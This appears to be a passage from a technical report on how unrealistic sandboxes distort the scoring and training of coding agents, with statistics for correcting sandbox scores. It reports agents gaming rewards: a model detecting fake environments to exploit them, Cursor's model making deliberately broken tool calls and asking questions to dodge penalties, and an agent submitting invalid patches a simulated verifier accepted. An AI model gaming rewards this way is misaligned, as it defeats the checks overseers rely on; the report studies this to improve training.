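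The lighter sandbox passed every patch that had passed in the containers, 67 from the smaller agent and 192 from the larger one. It also passed seven more from the smaller agent and 11 more from the larger one. The researchers traced all 18 extra passes to tasks with known problems. They could not get nine tasks working in the new sandbox and counted them as passed whatever the patch did. For other tasks, they had removed tests that needed the network or a different package version. Counting the nine tasks as unsupported would have given a fairer comparison, because their passes did not depend on whether the patch worked.

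This method can't measure how memory limits affect an agent while it works, because the limits influence which patch it writes. Measuring that effect requires repeated runs in both environments. *RSIHub* (2026), which presents a framework for agents that improve themselves, compares running an unchanged agent directly with running it through the framework. In one test with Codex, two direct runs gave the same verdict on 88% of tasks, while a direct run and a framework run agreed on only 82%. Direct runs therefore disagreed on 12% of tasks even without the framework. The framework may have caused the additional six points of disagreement, but with only three repetitions, some of that could be chance. The difference was not visible in the overall score, which was 61.4 through the framework and ranged from 60.7 to 65.2 in the direct runs.

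The same problem arises when someone moves a whole benchmark to new software. Shi and colleagues have converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format called Harbor. They first run the reference solutions, which can expose differences between sandbox providers. On FeatureBench, all 200 passed in Docker and 198 passed on the cloud service Modal. One failure was a download that timed out, and the other was a crash in the scientific library SciPy.

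They then run the same agent on the original and converted benchmarks, usually three times each. A conversion passes if the averages agree within a margin based on their standard errors. This helps catch large mistakes, but noisy results make it easier to pass because they widen the margin. If runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.2, so a conversion that made the benchmark two points easier could often pass. The check would be stricter with more runs, or if the whole confidence interval for the difference had to fall within a fixed limit.

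### What to publish with a score

Model developers know that these settings matter. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, warns that results can vary drastically with the harness and the sandbox's resources. To avoid putting competitors at a disadvantage, the report mostly uses their scores from official announcements. This is fair to each competitor, but the comparison may combine scores obtained under different limits. Readers can judge how much that matters only if everyone publishes the details below.

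| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed resources and kill limit | For Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the specified amount and three times that amount |
| Time limit | Eight hours per task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Isolation software and its version | gVisor, with or without the fixes made for Tencent's cases |
| Hardware | The processor model, and the number of cores for each task |
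| Treatment of crashes | Which ones count as failures, and which ones lead to a new attempt |
| Repeated runs | The number of runs and the standard deviation between them |

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making programs faster, is a good model for reporting resource limits and handling failed runs. It specifies the exact processor, four or eight cores and 4 to 32 gigabytes of memory per task, and an eight-hour limit. It excludes runs that a service failure interrupted, but if the agent runs out of memory, the verifier still scores whatever the agent submitted. Excluding those runs too would inflate the score of an agent that tends to run out of memory on the hardest tasks.

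The host's hardware matters even when every container has the same limits. Tan and colleagues warn that the number of processors a Python program detects may differ from the number its container may use. On a host with 96 cores, a test runner that starts one worker per detected core could start 96 workers in a container limited to four cores. The workers might together exceed the memory limit, while the same tests would pass in the same container on an eight-core host.

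## What does an agent learn from training in an unrealistic sandbox?

An unrealistic sandbox can teach an agent habits that fail in real use, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward there. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the agent keeps those changes on every machine it later works on, and correcting the sandbox doesn't undo them. In an evaluation, an unrealistic memory limit makes the score misleading but doesn't change the model, so rerunning the test with a better limit corrects the score.

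### How a gap becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task several times and a verifier scores each attempt. A common method then makes the agent more likely to repeat actions from attempts that scored above average and less likely to repeat actions from those that scored below.

Suppose a task asks for a program that reads XML files, and the sandbox image already contains the package `lxml`. Four of eight attempts leave `lxml` out of the manifest, but all eight programs work in the sandbox. The table shows how the reward depends on where the verifier runs the programs and on whether the system subtracts a small penalty for longer attempts.

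| Verifier | Reward with `lxml` listed | Reward without it | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the agent's image | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Runs in the agent's image, with a length penalty | 0.97 | 0.99 | Leaving it out |
| Installs from the manifest on a clean machine, with a length penalty | 0.97 | −0.01 | Listing it |

The difference in the second row is tiny, but some training methods magnify it. They divide each attempt's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, which turns 0.01 into 1. Training then reinforces forgetting the manifest as strongly as writing a working program instead of a broken one. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company penalises length when it trains its coding model, but leaves out this division because it greatly inflates small differences between equally correct attempts.

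Fixed paths and missing error handling can spread in the same way. A program that always opens `/workspace/config.json` and has no code to handle a slow reply is shorter than one that allows for other paths and delays. It passes just as often in a sandbox where the folder always exists and every reply is instant.

### Four gaps borrowed from robotics

Robotics engineers have long trained robots in simulators and then found that they perform worse in the real world. Liu, Chen and colleagues propose treating the problems of AI agents as the same simulation-to-reality gap. They divide it according to the four parts of a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent acting in an environment. A coding agent can meet all four kinds of gap:

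| Part | In the sandbox | In real use | Habit that training may reinforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation (what the agent sees) | The task describes the bug precisely | The user pastes a log full of unrelated warnings | Acting on the first clue |
| Action (what the agent can do) | The agent may install system packages | The user's machine refuses | Installing whatever is missing |
| Transition (what an action leads to) | Every download succeeds at once | A download stops halfway | Assuming that a command worked |
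| Reward (what counts as success) | The tests pass | The user also has to maintain the code | Writing only for the tests |

The observation gap is easy to see in benchmarks. The tasks Cursor collected from its own engineers' sessions have a median description length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examined.

Liu, Chen and colleagues set out a research agenda and run no experiments. Their only table of results comes from another study, in which models called software tools in response to requests in several languages. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, often because it chose the right tool but filled in a Chinese value where the program required an English one. This shows that a change in what an agent observes can make its actions invalid, but not that an unrealistic training environment was the cause. All five models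 made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo is presumably much rarer in training data.

### Varying the conditions on purpose

One of the remedies that the agenda takes from robotics is domain randomisation. Engineers vary the simulator's lighting, friction or weights at random during training, so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range the robot has already experienced. A training system for coding agents could draw new conditions for each task:

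- For package versions, it could pick a date from the past three years and install the packages that were current on that day.
- For latency, it could delay each reply from a service by anything from zero to 30 seconds.
- For errors, it could make one request in 20 fail with a timeout, a refusal or a rate limit.

All attempts at the same task should share the same conditions. Otherwise an attempt may score below average only because its download failed. The reference solution should also pass under the chosen conditions, or the agent may face an impossible task. If package versions vary only while the agent works, it may learn to check which version is present. It can learn to pin versions or write portable code only if the verifier starts from a different environment from the agent's.

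Two of the same researchers helped to test domain randomisation on agents that call tools. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, confusing duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions to the training examples for a model with three billion parameters, but deliberately left out runtime errors. In the test, the harness returned an error, such as a timeout or a refused login, in response to the model's first call and checked whether the model's next call was correct.

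| Training | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy after a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| No tool training beyond the original model | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The second row is the clearest evidence that clean training can harm a model. Imitation barely changed the model's accuracy under clean conditions but almost eliminated its ability to recover, presumably because the examples rarely showed a failed call. Clean reinforcement learning did much less damage. The drop from 37.1% to 32.3% could be chance, although two other small models also got slightly worse at recovering.

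Training on altered examples improved recovery even though none of them contained a runtime error. A second version that left about half the examples unaltered reached 42.6%. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence. Across 1,194 tests, the model gave up without making another call about 240 times, down from 380, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462.

A retry can do harm by duplicating an order that a shop has already saved but has been slow to confirm. A training system that rewards retries therefore needs to check the final state as well as the agent's next call.

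Training works better when it varies the condition that causes failures than when it varies only other conditions. On tests with misleading tool descriptions, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 23.0% when training included only other kinds of changes, and to 30.3% when it also included misleading descriptions. Training with a range of package dates is therefore unlikely to prepare an agent fully for a slow network.

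These tests are themselves simulated and cover single requests, not whole programming tasks. The models are also small by current standards, but size alone didn't solve the problem. After a runtime error, Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 percentage points and the smaller Qwen3-8B lost 29.3.

### What simulated tools can teach

Despite these risks, agents can learn useful skills in simulated environments. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to imitate the replies of more than 20,000 tools, then used it to train agents. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B invents the tasks, plays the user, simulates the tools and scores the result. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite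 the tools of 1,174 real servers as Python functions that run without the original services, and kept 707 of the servers after testing and filtering.

| Study | Training environment | Test environment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Simulated web search | Live web search | Score rose from 0.328 to 0.418, compared with 0.424 after training on live search |
| Tang and colleagues | Everything simulated by Qwen3-8B | Two benchmarks, both sandboxes | Qwen3-8B's score on multi-turn tool use rose from 39.9% to 46.4% |
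| Shi, Zhao and colleagues | Python versions of real tools | Three benchmarks, all sandboxes | 46.5% on simulated retail tasks, compared with 25.4% after training on a rival dataset |

Ren and colleagues provide the best evidence of transfer because their agent was tested on a live search service. Training in simulation was also about six times as fast, at 105 seconds per step instead of 661. But the simulator was given the correct answer to each question and used it to write the search results, which a real search engine can't do. Searching also changes nothing on the server, so the simulator didn't have to keep track of state, where language models make many of their errors.

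The simulator did worse on a retrieval tool unlike those it had learned to imitate. An agent trained only on simulated replies reached an accuracy of 0.34 by step 40, and then its performance collapsed. An agent trained on the simulator for 30 steps and then on the real tool for 70 reached 0.41, about the same as an agent trained only on the real tool (0.40). The early simulated training did no lasting harm here, but it saved little time overall.

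In the third experiment, an agent rewrote programs for graphics processors, and the simulator, which had extra training on real results, predicted whether each program would compile, work and run fast. After 40 training steps with the simulator, 5% of the agent's programs were at least as fast as the standard version, compared with 8% after training with real compilation and timing. None of the untrained agent's programs were that fast. Training with the simulator took about an hour and a half, compared with 17 hours for real compilation and timing.

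Tang and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't need to reproduce the world exactly. An agent that asks for the weather in Seattle can learn to choose the right tool, enter the city and read the reply, even if the temperature is invented. This argument is convincing when the agent would learn the same thing from any plausible reply, but less so when it has to learn how a particular service behaves, such as a booking system that rejects overlapping reservations.

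Their simulated verifier is a bigger concern. In a check of 410 attempts, a rule-based scorer rejected 28% of those the verifier had accepted. That figure somewhat overstates the verifier's error rate, because the scorer also rejected some correct answers. Results also depended heavily on how fast the tasks became harder. When the researchers gave the agent the largest number of tools from the start, its multi-turn score fell from 39.9% before training to 27.4%.

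The last row of the table shows the gain over another dataset, not over the model before training. Shi, Zhao and colleagues used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and their results on the other benchmarks were more mixed. Their tools came from real software, but the language model had simplified 4,157 of the 9,488 they kept. Their tasks also needed longer chains of dependent tool calls than the other dataset's, so the realism of the tools may not explain the gain. To isolate the effect of realism, they would have to generate equally complex tasks for invented tools.

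### Software agents that never run the code

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates part of a software engineering agent's sandbox. The agent reads and edits real files, but when it runs a program or a test, a language model predicts the output. Another model predicts whether the finished patch passes its tests. Both models are given the correct patch, which is hidden from the agent.

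This removes the need to build a container for each project, so the researchers could use 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories, including projects that would not build. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate successful simulated sessions raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning in simulation raised it to 55.0%. The final tests ran in real containers, which are still sandboxes.

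To isolate the effect of simulation, Sun and colleagues used the same expert agents to collect 5,700 sessions in real containers and 5,700 in the simulator. A model trained to imitate the real sessions scored 51.4%, and one trained to imitate the simulated sessions scored 52.2%, a difference of only four tasks out of 500. The simulator was still far from perfect, since another agent's benchmark score fell from 68.4% to 60.2% when it had to rely on the simulator's best version.

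A likely explanation is that an agent can recover from a slightly wrong error message by reading the code or running another command. The training also taught the model to imitate the expert's reasoning and actions, not the simulated output.

A wrong verdict is more damaging because it determines which behaviour training reinforces. Sun and colleagues tried a version of their test predictor that gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the agent's sessions became much shorter, and it began submitting invalid patches that the predictor accepted. Training remained stable when the predictor reasoned first. In their comparison, reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

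Agents can train with real code execution without using containers. Yuan and colleagues also use their lighter sandbox, which isolates each task in a private folder, for reinforcement learning. Preparing an environment takes about a quarter as long as it does with containers, and the trained agents score about as well.

### Training in a copy of the product

Cursor instead trains Composer 2 with the same harness its customers use and equivalent tools, in environments that imitate their sessions. According to a conference summary from AI Engineer, the cloud machines that run Cursor's product also serve as training environments.

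In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads the research on Composer 2, says one reason for this effort is that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then tries tricks that earn more reward there. He also says copying is limited because some services are difficult to set up, such as the running database needed to test a change to a database.

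Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users are even harder to simulate. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real users' reactions, and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, this increased the share of edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

Cursor's model learned bad habits even though it trained with real users and machines. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Both habits came from flaws in the reward, which Cursor had to correct to stop them.

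Live training can't replace simulation entirely. A training system can attempt a simulated task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but a live user normally gives it one attempt. Bad live answers also frustrate customers, whereas a failed simulation only uses computing time. Cassano says the model therefore has to be good before live training begins.

Cursor's account is useful because the company can observe real use. The account shows that the method can produce a strong product, but it doesn't show how much the realism contributed, because it includes no comparison between Composer 2 and a version trained in less realistic environments.

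### Realism first, or variety first?

The case for realism is strongest when the trained agent goes straight from the simulator to real use. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) calls a simulator used this way a "digital twin" and argues that it must closely match the real system. A rougher simulator is enough for developing a training method that will later learn from real data. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which presents a simulated company for training agents, warns that synthetic data may contain artificial patterns that limit transfer. It credits its results to quality, diversity and realism together, so the results don't show how much realism contributes by itself.

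Other developers put variety and volume first. *CLI-Gym* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, trained agents on 100 sessions drawn from varying numbers of repositories, and those trained on more repositories did better. Adding sessions also helped, but the gains levelled off after about 200. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 problems of one type with training on 5,000 of each of four types. On coding problems, the model trained on the varied set did slightly worse with a single attempt but better with ten.

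Recent projects pursue variety on a large scale. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes 10,159 environments in 17 subject areas, in which agents rebuild whole repositories. *CodeMidas* (2026) creates tasks automatically from existing source code, and training on them raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 63.7% to 72.2%. The paper also treats reliable verifiers as essential, alongside variety. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes 120,000 coding tasks that all use real environments, though 30,000 of the task descriptions are synthetic, and another 50,000 general tasks that use synthetic environments.

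The experiments suggest prioritising an accurate verifier, then variety, then exact imitation of every tool. Sun and colleagues' agent learned well from imperfect command output but badly from unreliable verdicts, and Cursor's model exploited faulty rewards even in live use. For coding agents, a training system could run most attempts in cheap, varied sandboxes but install each finished program on a clean machine before rewarding it. It could introduce real services towards the end of training, as in Ren and colleagues' mixed schedule.

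This order is still a judgment, because nearly all the final tests took place in other sandboxes. An agent that relies on preinstalled packages can score well on SWE-bench Verified, where the packages are always present. Researchers could run a direct test by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with a verifier that uses the agent's own image and one with a verifier that installs packages from the manifest. They would then have both copies write new programs and count how many from each ran on clean machines.

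## How much realism does a score need before it can be trusted?

How much realism a score needs depends on how someone will use it. A developer may be deciding whether to release one program, a company may be choosing between two agents, and an operations team may want to know how many of next month's programs will fail. A sandbox can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* likewise argues that the test environment should match the claim being made, and that controlled and live tests complement each other.

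### Ranking well and forecasting badly

Suppose a team measures how often three agents' programs work in production, and compares the results with scores from two sandboxes:

| Agent | Production | Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| B | 55% | 85% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 56% |

Sandbox 1 ranks the agents correctly, but each of its scores is 30 points too high. Sandbox 2's scores are all within six points of the correct values, and their average is exactly right, but a company that chose the agent with its highest score would get the worst one.

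Passing in either sandbox is not enough to show that an individual program is safe to release. In Sandbox 1, 90 of every 100 programs from agent A pass but only 60 work, so at least one pass in three is false. In Sandbox 2, 54 pass and 60 work, so anywhere from none to 40 of the passes could be false. Finding the actual number requires comparing each program's sandbox result with its result in real use, as in the four-way table near the start of this report.

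A sandbox ranks agents correctly if its error is about the same for each of them, which is unlikely when agents have different habits. In Vangala and Malik's C++ tasks, for example, missing system libraries caused 28 of Claude Code's 50 projects to fail and none of Gemini's. In an image with those libraries, Claude Code's first-attempt success rate could have risen from 36% to 92%, above Gemini's 80%.

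*ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates simulated services for testing agents, defends less realistic environments. It argues that the skills an agent needs, such as choosing a tool, filling in its parameters and recovering from errors, depend on a service's interface and not on the server behind it. It acknowledges that real interfaces change over time and have more complicated logins, but considers both irrelevant to these skills. This is a reasonable argument for comparing how well agents use tools, but it doesn't justify releasing a program, because a renamed field or an expired token can stop the program even if the rest of the code is good.

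### How well do simulated robots predict real ones?

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) measured how well a simulator predicted the real-world performance of nine navigation agents. The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a room, made a 3D scan of it, and tested each agent on the same routes in the virtual room and on a wheeled robot in the real one. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

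They then calculated the correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores. A value of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, lists this correlation as one of the field's measures of simulator quality. A constant error doesn't affect the correlation, so Sandbox 1 in the example above has a correlation of 1 even though its scores are 30 points too high.

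With the simulator settings from a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Almost every agent succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. On a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and nine of the 36 pairs of agents changed order between simulation and reality.

One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, while the real robot stopped on contact. Agents had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no random error. It raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.84 and reduced the number of reversed pairs to five. It also reduced the forecasts' average error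 in the route score, calculated from the paper's figures, from 0.14 to 0.05.

In this study, adding random movement errors to the simulation made its predictions worse, even though real robots never move exactly as instructed. The researchers suspect that their model of the errors was wrong. Likewise, adding random delays to a simulated web service may not help if the real service is slow in a different way.

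The 0.84 figure is probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine agents and room. A fairer test would apply those settings to new agents.

### Agents tested in both settings

Several recent studies have run language-model agents on matched tasks in simulated and real settings. In one of them, *RobotAgentBench* (2026), Codex controlled robots and averaged 34.2 in simulation and 31.9 in reality, with 30 trials of each task in each setting. Another system, OpenWAM-Alpha, had nearly the same average in both (8.5 and 8.2), but its score for handling objects fell from 14.5 to 10.0 and its score for reasoning rose from 12.5 to 15.0. A system's average can therefore be similar in simulation and reality even when its scores for particular skills differ.

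*LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) reports broadly similar results for GPT-6 Astra in simulation and on a real robot, but it used only three trials per task in each setting. An agent that succeeds in all three trials could still have a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The study can support a comparison of whole groups of tasks, but not of individual tasks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people, using the same agent and 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. According to the paper, simulated users are suitable for broad comparisons of models, but claims about real users should be checked with people.

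Other researchers compare only the order of the models. *AgentVQA* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on an interactive benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.895, where 1 means an identical order. With 12 models, this means a typical model's rank differed by one or two places. That is close enough for drawing up a shortlist but not for choosing between models with adjacent ranks. The figure also comes from the most closely matching category of questions, and correlations for the others were lower.

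These studies cover robots, conversations and images. None covers finished programs that move from a sandbox to production, so only the studies' method, not their results, can be applied to coding agents.

### Finding the differences that matter

Making a sandbox identical to production would be expensive and often impossible. A team can instead find out which differences change verdicts:

1. List the known differences, such as packages, network access, permissions, data and memory.
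2. Take a fixed set of finished programs and run them twice in the unchanged sandbox, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
3. Change one setting to match production, run every program again, and then restore the setting. Do this for each difference in turn.
4. Count the passes that became failures separately from the failures that became passes, since the two cancel out in the overall score.
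5. Run every program once more with all the changes in place.
6. Make the sandbox match production where many verdicts changed, and leave the other differences alone unless a rare failure would be very costly.

Anthropic's comparison of resource limits and Tencent's comparison of isolation software both follow the principle of changing one thing at a time. Suppose a team does this with 200 programs, of which 160 originally passed:

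| Change | Passes that became failures | Failures that became passes |
|---|---|---|
| None (a second run) | 1 | 1 |
| Install packages from the manifest on a clean image | 14 | 0 |
| Reduce memory from 16 to 2 gigabytes | 3 | 1 |
| Allow network access | 0 | 6 |
| Use production-sized data | 9 | 0 |
| All four changes together | 31 | 6 |

The clean installation should come first because it exposes the most false passes and costs little. Production-sized data should come next, though it may need more storage and time. The memory limit changed only four verdicts, and two of those changes could be due to chance. The team should repeat those runs before spending money on the limit.

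A change that affects none of the 200 programs may still affect other kinds of program. If these 200 are a random sample, the true share of affected programs is probably below 1.5%. But if none of them uses a database, the test can't detect database faults.

This method applies only to finished programs. For settings that affect an agent while it works, the team needs to run the agent repeatedly in each environment, as Anthropic did in its comparison.

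### Failures that need two changes

Of the programs in the table above that originally passed, at most 26 failed after a single change (14 + 3 + 9), but 31 failed in the combined run. At least five programs therefore failed only in the combined run. One or two might have failed by chance, but the others probably needed two changes at once to fail.

Suppose a program starts one worker for each processor core, and every worker uses 200 megabytes of memory:

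| Environment | Cores | Memory available | Memory needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 4 | 4 GB | 0.8 GB | Pass |
| Only the cores changed | 16 | 4 GB | 3.2 GB | Pass |
| Only the memory changed | 4 | 2 GB | 0.8 GB | Pass |
| Production | 16 | 2 GB | 3.2 GB | Fail |

If a program fails only when two settings change together, changing one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Testing every combination would catch the fault, but ten differences between the sandbox and real use, with two settings each, produce 1,024 environments. Testing only the pairs would still take 45 runs of every program.

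An easier method is to start from the production settings and undo one change at a time. Restoring either the sandbox's memory or its number of cores makes this program pass again, so both settings show up as causes. However, working backwards can miss faults when a program has more than one. If a program lacks a package and also uses too much memory, fixing only one problem still leaves it failing. Working forwards from the sandbox reveals both. It therefore makes sense to work in both directions and to investigate individually any program whose failure neither explains.

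The combined run can include only the differences on the team's list. If nobody listed the production server's proxy, every environment in the experiment will lack it. The team therefore has to do some runs in production.

### What 100 working programs establish

Suppose a team randomly chooses 100 programs that passed in the sandbox, runs them in production, and finds that all of them work. If a share *p* of all sandbox passes were false, meaning that the program fails in production, the chance of finding no false passes among the 100 would be (1 − *p*)^100. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the 95% upper bound on the share of false passes is about 3%. When every tested program works, dividing three by the number of programs gives approximately the same bound.

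| False passes among 100 randomly chosen passes | 95% upper bound on the share of false passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 7.6% |

To show that fewer than 1% of passes are false, a team needs to check 299 passing programs and find that all of them work. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Whether 3% is acceptable depends on how much damage a false pass would do. It may be fine for internal scripts that developers can easily fix, but for programs that move money, it could mean that one release in 33 loses money.

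The bound applies only if the 100 programs are chosen at random. If developers pick the ones they trust most, the rest may be worse. The bound also covers only programs that passed in the sandbox. To learn how much good code the sandbox rejects, the team would have to test a sample of the programs that failed.

Individual programs still need their own tests, because a bound of 3% describes the typical risk for a program that passes. A reviewer who notices that a particular program never renews its login token has good reason to expect problems with it despite the bound.

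### Correcting a sandbox score with a few production runs

Sandbox runs are easy to do in large numbers, but their results may be systematically wrong. A small number of production runs avoids that bias but gives an imprecise estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine many predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. The paper develops the method for machine-learning predictions, but a sandbox result can also serve as a prediction of what will happen in production.

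Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The estimate of the production success rate is then:

estimate = sandbox average + average of (production result − sandbox result)

The second average comes from paired runs. A false pass contributes −1, a false failure contributes +1, and a correct verdict contributes 0. If the paired runs are separate from the other sandbox runs, the standard error, which measures the estimate's typical random error, is:

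standard error = √(variance of the differences / paired runs + variance of the sandbox results / sandbox runs)

Suppose 1,000 programs have a sandbox success rate of 80%, and the team runs another 100 in both environments. It finds three false passes and no false failures. The average difference is −0.03, so the estimate is 77%. The variance of the differences is 0.03 − 0.03², or 0.0291, and that of the sandbox results is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Putting these into the formula gives:

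√(0.0291 / 100 + 0.16 / 1,000) = 0.021

The standard error is therefore about two percentage points. The 100 production runs alone would have given about four points. The team would have needed almost 400 production runs to reach the same precision without the sandbox.

The benefit depends on how often the two environments disagree:

| Result of 100 paired runs | Estimate | Standard error with the correction | Standard error from the production runs alone |
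|---|---|---|---|
| 3 false passes, no false failures | 77% | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 15 false passes, 2 false failures | 67% | 4.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 10 false passes, 10 false failures | 80% | 4.6 points | 4.0 points |

With 15 false passes and two false failures, the 1,000 sandbox runs barely improve the estimate, and with ten of each, they make it less certain. In the second case the errors cancel out, so the sandbox average is exactly right, but so many individual verdicts are wrong that the correction adds more uncertainty than the sandbox runs remove.

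*PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem with a version of the method that gives the sandbox results less weight when they are less reliable. With ten errors of each kind, the best weight is about one third, and the standard error falls to 3.7 points, slightly lower than with production runs alone.

With three false passes in 100 paired runs, even an unlimited number of sandbox runs would leave a standard error of 1.7 points. After the first 1,000 sandbox runs, a team that wants more precision should therefore spend its money on paired runs.

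The formula also fails when the 100 pairs contain no disagreements. The measured variance of the differences is then zero, so the formula treats the sandbox as if it were known never to make mistakes. The bound in the previous section works better in that case. With only a few disagreements, the formula is approximate, and a method designed for small samples is safer.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method also assumes that the paired runs and the other sandbox runs are random samples of the same kinds of task. If the 1,000 programs include payment systems and the 100 paired ones do not, the correction may be wrong for the payment systems.

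### Savings on real trials

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They tested 60 real objects alongside virtual copies, and added up to 700 other virtual objects. For one control program, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. The extra simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160, which reduced the number of real trials needed for that precision by more than 25%. For a second control program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

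When the researchers left out the hardest of four starting positions, the second program's correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulations no longer saved any real trials. That position had been hard in both the simulation and the real trials, so it probably accounted for much of the earlier agreement. The simulation results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but didn't predict smaller differences. Similarly, if a coding sandbox's tasks are a mixture of trivial and nearly impossible ones, its scores may correlate well with production even though they don't predict which programs for moderately difficult tasks will work.

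The savings are modest but useful, since each real trial needs a person and a robot. However, most of the virtual objects came from a different collection than the real ones, and the statistical guarantee holds only if the two collections are similar enough.

### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models propose programs and automatic evaluators score them. It produced a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A bad assignment can strand resources, for example by leaving a machine with plenty of free memory but no free processors to run another job.

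The rule considers only machines that Borg has already found suitable. For each one, it divides the processor capacity that the job needs by the free capacity, giving *c*, and does the same for memory, giving *m*. It then calculates:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The machine with the highest score gets the job. Suppose a job needs two cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with four cores and 16 gigabytes free has *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.5, so it scores −3. A machine with four cores and 64 gigabytes free has *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.125, so it scores about −4.9. The rule chooses the first machine, which keeps its free cores and memory in proportion, because the second would be left with two cores and 56 gigabytes.

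Google developed the rule in a simulator based on records of past workloads, then tested it on recent workloads not used in the search. After the rule outperformed the existing one, Google installed it throughout its data centres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

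This simulator had the right amount of realism for its purpose. Google needed to know whether the new rule would waste less than the old one, and the simulator compared them using records of real demand. A mistake would also have done limited damage, because Borg had already checked that each machine could run the job. A poor choice would have wasted capacity but not put a job on a machine that was too small. However, the announcement gives no simulated figure to compare with the 0.7%, so the case doesn't show how accurately the simulator forecast the gain.

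*LAVA* (2024), a paper on another improvement to Borg, gives both kinds of figure. One of its methods predicts how long each virtual machine will run and groups those likely to finish at about the same time. This leaves more computers completely empty, so Google can switch them off or use them for large jobs. The table shows the increase in the percentage of empty computers:

| Test | Increase, in percentage points |
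|---|---|
| Simulation, average of 24 groups of computers | 6.1 |
| Live comparison within three groups | 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 |
| Live use throughout two groups | 4.9 and 6.1 |
| All computers for one type of virtual machine | 4 |

The simulator ran the real scheduling code on recorded workloads, and the average processor use it predicted was within about 1.6% of the true figure. The method helped in every live test, so the simulation was a sound basis for a trial. It was less useful for forecasting the gain in a particular group, which ranged from about a third to one and a half times the simulated average. The workloads and dates also differed between tests, so this range isn't purely simulator error.

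During an early deployment, the engineers also found that the scheduler was calling the prediction model incorrectly. Releases still need monitoring even when the simulator shares production's code.

### Gradual release

Google tried the new scheduler on part of its fleet before using it everywhere. Many software teams similarly send a small share of requests to a new version, watch for errors, and increase the share in stages. The first stage, called a canary release, limits the damage from a false pass and shows how the program performs with real users.

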